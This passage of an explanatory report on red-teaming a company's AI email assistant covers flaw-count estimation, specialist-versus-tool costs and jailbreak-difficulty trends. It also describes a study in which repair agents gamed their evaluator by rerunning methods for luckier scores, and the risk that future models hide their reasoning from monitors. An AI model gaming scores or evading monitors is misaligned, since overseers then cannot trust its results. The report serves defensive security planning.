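Even when its assumptions hold, the estimate is rough. With 100 flaws, the overlap would usually fall between 6 and 14 by chance, giving estimates from 167 down to 71. People must also decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. If they matched two more pairs, the estimate would drop from 100 to 83.

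A larger error arises when some flaws are easy for everybody. Imagine that the assistant has 20 easy flaws and 180 hard ones:

| | Flaws that exist | Found by tools | Found by specialists | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Hard | 180 | 24 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100, although there are 200 flaws and 145 of them remain undiscovered. The easy flaws account for most of the overlap and make the search look more thorough than it was. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right answers, 20 and 180. In practice, nobody knows which undiscovered flaws are hard, and an overlap of two is too small to rely on.

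The formula overestimates the number of flaws when the two groups look in different places. Suppose the assistant has 60 flaws in how the model behaves and 40 in the software around it. The tools find 36 of the first kind and 4 of the second, while the specialists find 5 and 20. About 5 flaws will appear on both lists, so the formula gives 40 × 25 / 5 = 200, twice the true number. If the groups shared no findings, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

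People and tools are likely to produce both errors. They tend to find the same outdated libraries and default passwords, which lowers the estimate, and to specialise in different parts of the system, which raises it. These effects may not cancel out. Flaws that neither group could find don't affect the overlap, so the formula leaves them out.

In the two-week test, the specialist started from the tools' overnight results. This is a good way to find flaws, but it makes the estimate of remaining flaws unreliable because the two searches aren't independent. If the specialist spends the test confirming the tools' findings, the overlap grows and the assistant appears to have few flaws left. The company should have people and tools work separately for a day or two before sharing results.

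More independent searchers would improve the estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors when people are checking software documents. The method also assumes that the system stays the same between searches, which may not be true if the supplier updates the model partway through.

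A more basic objection is that there may be no meaningful total to estimate. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) finds no reason to think the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited in practice. He recommends distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks. The objection is particularly strong for language models because an attacker can word an injection in endless ways. Counting causes makes the total more manageable, but the company still has to decide where one cause ends and another begins.

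*STADS* (2018) estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new flaw, without needing to know the total number of flaws. This chance is roughly the number of flaws seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 10,000 random tests have revealed 20 flaws, and 4 of these appeared only once, the chance is 4 in 10,000. The company should expect to run about 2,500 more tests before it finds another flaw, which helps it decide when to stop.

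The same reasoning, applied to the university test, suggests that more than half of an eleventh professional's valid findings would have been new. The ten professionals filed 69 valid reports covering 49 flaws. Given how many people reported the two common flaws, at least 39 of the 49 must have been found by only one person. The calculation is approximate because a person doesn't report the same flaw twice.

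This approach predicts only what more of the same testing would find. A tool that has stopped finding new flaws may have exhausted the attacks it can generate, and a specialist might find another flaw within the hour. The approach also assumes that attempts are independent, so it suits a program that picks attacks at random better than one that learns from its failures.

### What the specialists add

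The company could pay for more tool runs instead of a specialist, so it needs to know which adds more for the same money. The table compares three tests of similar versions of the assistant. All the figures are invented, and the points use the severity weights from the university test.

| | Tools, $6,000 | Tools, $15,000 | Tools and a specialist, $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws (8 points) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
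| High (5 points) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium (3 points) | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Low (2 points) | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| All flaws | 19 | 27 | 30 |
| Severity points | 56 | 77 | 111 |
| Points per $1,000 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 7.4 |

The useful comparison is between two ways of spending the next $9,000, because the first $6,000 mostly buys the easy findings, and the company can't buy those again. More tool runs add 21 points, or about 2.3 per $1,000, while the specialist adds 55, or about 6.1 per $1,000. A manager who looked only at overall points per $1,000 would choose the cheapest test and dismiss the specialist.

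The specialist's lead comes mostly from the severity of the flaws found. By count alone the two options are nearly tied, with the specialist finding 11 more flaws and the extra tool runs finding 8 more. The company should also try other weights, since a decision that changes when a critical flaw is worth 6 points instead of 8 isn't reliable. Here, the specialist comes out ahead under any reasonable weights, because the extra tool runs found no additional critical flaws and only one additional high-severity flaw.

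Costs should include the hours that staff spend checking false reports and supervising the tools, because leaving them out favours automation. The points also omit much of what a specialist does, such as correcting a faulty grader or stopping a dangerous test. If the specialist wrote the scenarios, the first two tests also depended on that work and didn't test the tools alone.

The result of a single comparison could be luck, since one critical flaw is worth 8 points. For a fairer result, the company can randomly divide its scenarios into two groups, test one with tools alone and the other with tools and a specialist, then swap the methods at the next test. After four or five rounds, it should know whether the specialist's advantage is real.

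### A one-page scorecard

Someone who doesn't run the tests should fill in the scorecard every quarter. It has no overall score, because combining the lines could let a good result hide a bad one. The figures below are invented.

Serious findings rose from 6 to 10, more likely because testing improved than because the assistant got worse. The standard test broke the assistant in fewer scenarios than before, and the team found more of the planted flaws. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so the company should wait another quarter or two before relying on them.

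| What it measures | Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Scenarios broken by the standard test | 9 of 30 | 6 of 30 | Were the tools, settings and budget the same? |
| System | Median expert hours to first success in five fixed scenarios | 6 | 11 | Did the same specialist do it, and do failures count? |
| Skill | Planted flaws found | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | Were the flaws new and varied? |
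| Skill | False reports | 5 of 25 | 3 of 33 | Did testers hold back uncertain findings? |
| Skill | Serious flaws that only the specialist found | 3 | 7 | Did the tools have a fair chance to find them? |
| Programme | Serious findings confirmed | 6 | 10 | Does each have a separate cause? |
| Programme | Share of the threat model covered | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 | Has anyone removed a difficult combination? |
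| Programme | Serious findings fixed, contained and open | 4, 0 and 2 | 6, 1 and 3 | Who accepted the risk of the open ones? |
| Programme | Median days to fix, including unfixed findings | 26 | 21 | Did the clock start when the tester reported the flaw? |
| Programme | Fixed flaws that returned | 2 of 15 | 1 of 14 | Did the retest use new wordings and enough repeats? |
| Programme | Estimated flaws missed | About 20 | About 15 | Did people and tools search separately? |
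| Programme | Severity points from an extra $9,000 | Not measured | Specialist 55, tools 21 | Do the costs include checking and supervision? |

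## Adjusting the balance as models improve

In the last line of the scorecard, a specialist adds more than extra tool runs do for the same money. A year later, the comparison could have a different result, because the supplier may have given the email assistant a model that resists more attacks, and the company may have a stronger attacker model. Whether the specialist should then do less of the work depends on which parts of the job the better tools can do.

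### A forecast for human attackers

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) argue that people will become less effective at jailbreaking as models overtake them. They tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model attacking the other. Each attacker tried to get its target to comply with 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. The success rates are therefore closer to per-scenario rates than per-attempt rates.

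The researchers measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Models with higher scores were better attackers and usually harder targets. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target outscored the attacker, so the gap between their scores predicted the result better than the attacker's score alone.

They calculate the gap by converting each score p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and subtracting the target's value from the attacker's. For a typical target, the success rate s then follows

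ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

For their forecast, Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker would score 89.8% on the exam and never improve. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Target's exam score | Forecast success rate for a person |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8%, the same as the person's | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The attackers in this study were all models, and an exam score may be a poor measure of a person's skill. Even the models' success as attackers correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences than in technical subjects. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion matters, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly. They also acknowledge that people can use what they discover in one request in the next, whereas the attacks they tested started afresh each time. And 25 attempts is very few for a determined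 person, given the tens of thousands of attempts on Crucible's hardest challenge.

The forecast also assumes that the person works unaided. A specialist who directs an attacker model can do more as the model improves with each release, so the specialist's own exam score is a poor measure of what the two can do together. The forecast is better evidence against relying on people who type prompts by hand than against employing specialists.

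### OpenAI's successive models

OpenAI has measured the same trend with a real attacker. It used GPT-Red, the attacker model it trained through self-play, to attack each of its models from GPT-5.3 onwards in its copy of the late-2025 injection competition. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every generation and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the recorded human attacks from the competition. The grader marked one attack as successful, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong.

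The 4% is an average across attempts, so an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed in a larger share of scenarios. OpenAI also tested the models without the additional safeguards its products include, and those safeguards would make a real attacker's job harder.

The decline partly reflects practice, since OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2.

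### Why old attacks are weak evidence

People wrote the recorded attacks against the models of late 2025, and nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. If 1,000 attacks of this kind all fail, the success rate for similar attacks is probably below 0.3%, but the result puts no limit on the success rate of attacks nobody has written yet.

A model that trains on a limited collection of attacks can learn to recognise those attacks without becoming much better at recognising others. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 was not trained on the recorded attacks, but the model had trained on GPT-Red's version of at least one strategy that the human entrants used.

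OpenAI's harder tests give a better idea of what new attacks could do. OpenAI kept the more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks out of training, along with several groups of tasks and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits and runs software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but these results are much worse than its perfect record against the human attacks.

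OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a later model, by replaying jailbreaks from earlier testing and running new searches with its latest attacker models. OpenAI separately reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a substantial improvement, but OpenAI chose the evaluations, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how long a skilled attacker would need to find a working jailbreak.

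### How many hours experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has the best public record of that effort. The institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests to the same model. They needed 10 minutes of expert time to find one for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. They have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested.

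The two times differ by a factor of about 40, but they are for somewhat different tasks. The testers broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public and had to develop a new one for the later model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) calls expert time a rough measure and says that his team devises more sophisticated attacks whenever the defences improve. If so, an hour of the team's time now represents more skill than it used to, and the defences have improved more than these times suggest.

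The improvement is also uneven. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across suppliers, recent models took from 30 minutes to five hours to break. He attributes these differences mainly to how much companies invest in particular defences. A company with an email assistant can't assume its supplier has invested in preventing the harms the company cares about, such as leaked salaries.

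Panfilov and colleagues think general capability largely determines how hard a model is to break, but the UK AI Security Institute found a much weaker relationship. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, a model's exam score explained 83% of the variation in its vulnerability, after they left out four early Llama models that were unusually robust. The institute compared models' scores on a different exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation.

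The institute's figure is more relevant to human attackers because people wrote the attacks. However, it measures average success, while Panfilov and colleagues recorded the best result that any attacker achieved against each target. The four Llama models also support the institute's explanation, since Panfilov and colleagues think safety training made these models unusually robust. A more capable model may therefore be easier to attack than an older one if its developer has done less to defend it.

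Newer tests show that defences have become stronger but attackers still succeed. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what it would cost to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs differed by a factor of more than 100.

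Citing OpenAI's documentation, the security vendor Penligent reports that the UK institute nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. Penligent adds that OpenAI fixed those particular attacks before release. The institute was therefore testing earlier versions than FAR.AI, which may explain why their results differed. The institute reportedly expected further red teaming to find similar attacks.

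OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It still employed expert testers and outside organisations, despite having the strongest tools and an obvious interest in saving labour, although this doesn't prove that people were necessary.

Human attacks become more expensive when experts need more hours to break a model, but tools also need more attempts against a better-defended model, so the longer hours don't necessarily favour tools. The institute's record gives no comparable times for tools working alone, so it can't show whether people's share of successful attacks is rising or falling.

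### Automated repair

Tools may also take over some of the work of fixing models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to repair ten alignment failures, or ways a model acts against its developer's or users' intentions. The failures included deception, giving in to jailbreaks and obeying planted instructions.

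Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time in a small open model. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote the code for it. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents used the scores to choose their next method and continued until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. A model that rose from 40% to 70%, for example, would close half the gap. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Scores for all ten failures also improved on a test the agents had never seen.

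For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each, and Chen and colleagues ran the experiments for them. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the reported $4 per agent per hour, five agents would cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $130 excludes the computing power for training and the work of preparing the tests.

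Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see their results and revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed an average of 20%, but Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

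A second experiment is stronger evidence that the agents needed little guidance. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs performed about equally well. An expert's starting idea apparently made no measurable difference for a failure that already had good tests.

That condition limits how much of the work agents can take over. Some failures are so new or rare that nobody has written a test for them, so agents have nothing to improve against. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The company with the email assistant could divide its repairs this way once someone has defined a safe response to a planted email.

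### Three reasons for keeping specialists

A company uses specialists to find what tools miss, check the tools, and take responsibility for the advice it bases decisions on. As tools improve, these reasons for using specialists weaken to different degrees.

Of the reasons to use human specialists, **finding what tools miss** is the one that weakens most as tools improve. Tools already vary attacks within a defined scenario better than people do. Specialists still have an advantage when nobody has yet described the harm, or when an attack depends on facts about the company that the tool lacks. This advantage may also shrink. In the university network test, the ARTEMIS agent beat nine professionals without a list of flaws to look for, and a company can give its tools more information about its systems each year.

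Checking the tools becomes easier in some ways and harder in others. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better at judging whether an attack had succeeded. But a grader's false reports matter more as the assistant becomes more secure, and stronger tools produce more output than a person can read.

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows why the checks also need to be tested. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and all ten winning methods passed. Yet the model's score for following instructions fell with all ten. Each drop alone was small enough to be chance, but if the methods had no real effect, all ten scores would fall in only about one in 1,000 experiments. Checking one method at a time could not reveal this pattern.

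The agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%), most often because an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a winning method. However, the monitor used the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not work with future models, which may hide more. Someone therefore has to test the monitor on examples of cheating it hasn't seen.

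Stronger tools barely reduce the need for someone to take responsibility. A manager decides which flaws to leave unfixed, and a specialist answers for the evidence behind that decision. An attacker model can't be held accountable to an employee whose salary leaked, or face consequences for bad advice. At OpenAI in June 2026, people let the evaluation continue after a tool raised the alarm.

This reason doesn't justify a large team, though. One person with enough knowledge and authority may be able to take responsibility for work done mostly by tools. That person must still be able to question the results, because approving a report that nobody in the company understands effectively leaves the decision to the tool.

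### When to move work

The company should reassign one job at a time, because a tool that writes excellent attacks may still be a poor grader. These signs would suit the email assistant:

| Job | Give more of it to tools when | Give more of it to people when |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks | The specialist has found no serious flaw that the tools missed for three or four quarters | An outsider breaks a scenario that the tools had reported as secure |
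| Choosing scenarios | The tool's proposals regularly include harms that staff accept as new and important | The assistant gains a permission or a group of users that the existing scenarios don't cover |
| Grading | A person finds almost no mistakes in a random sample of accepted and rejected results | Programmers can't reproduce several reports, or an attack succeeds by fooling the grader |
| Repairing | Fixes survive new attacks and the assistant still does its ordinary work | Flaws return, or small losses in usefulness appear after fix upon fix |
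| Supervising tests | Automatic controls stop every staged breach of the agreed scope | An agent goes outside the scope or a log is missing |

Even when supervision moves towards automatic controls, a person should keep the power to stop the test.

One quarter without a finding is weak evidence that the specialist has become unnecessary. A specialist who finds an average of one serious flaw per quarter that the tools miss has a 37% chance of finding none in any given quarter, and about a 5% chance of finding none for three quarters in a row. The company should also plant flaws to check that the specialist is still performing well, since a tired or distracted tester would find nothing either.

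Checking a grader also requires a large enough sample. If a person reviews 200 random verdicts and finds no mistakes, the grader's overall error rate is probably below 1.5%. The company should sample accepted and rejected results separately, because a grader with a low overall error rate can still miss most of the rare successes.

Work should move back to people faster than it moves to tools. Keeping a specialist on a job for six months too long wastes some money, but if the company removes the specialist too early, it may not notice the flaws it is missing, and by the time it does, the specialist may have left or lost the necessary skills. A single serious flaw that the tools overlooked is enough reason to bring a specialist back to that job while the company investigates.

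The company should keep giving people a random share of the scenarios, perhaps six of its 30 each quarter, before they see the tools' results, so that the comparison remains possible. Otherwise, the tools will eventually be the only source of findings, and nobody will know what the tools miss. These scenarios also let specialists practise the skills they need to check the tools.

### A schedule for review

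After every change to the assistant's model, permissions or filters, tools should replay the old attacks and search for new ones. The specialist should decide the same day whether the change also calls for new scenarios. A newer model needs this review even if the supplier describes it as safer, because its defences may have improved only against harms that matter less for this assistant.

Each quarter, the specialist and the manager who decides on severity should review the signs in the table alongside the scorecard. They should record any job they reassign, their reasons, and what would make them reverse the decision.

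Twice a year, the company should repeat the planted-flaw test with the best attacker model it can get, including on jobs it currently gives to people. In the UK institute's comparison, expert time rose from minutes to hours in six months, and a limit such as GPT-Red's weaker training in long conversations may disappear just as quickly. The specialist should take the same test so that the company compares the tool with current human performance.

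Once a year, an outside tester who hasn't seen the earlier findings should attack the assistant. If the tester finds serious flaws that both the company's specialist and its tools missed, changing the balance between them won't be enough, and the company should look for people or tools that use different methods.

Some events call for action before the next scheduled review. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model, because attackers can remove its safety training and use it to attack those systems. The company should also review the division of work immediately after a real attack occurs, an agent exceeds its scope, or its only specialist leaves.
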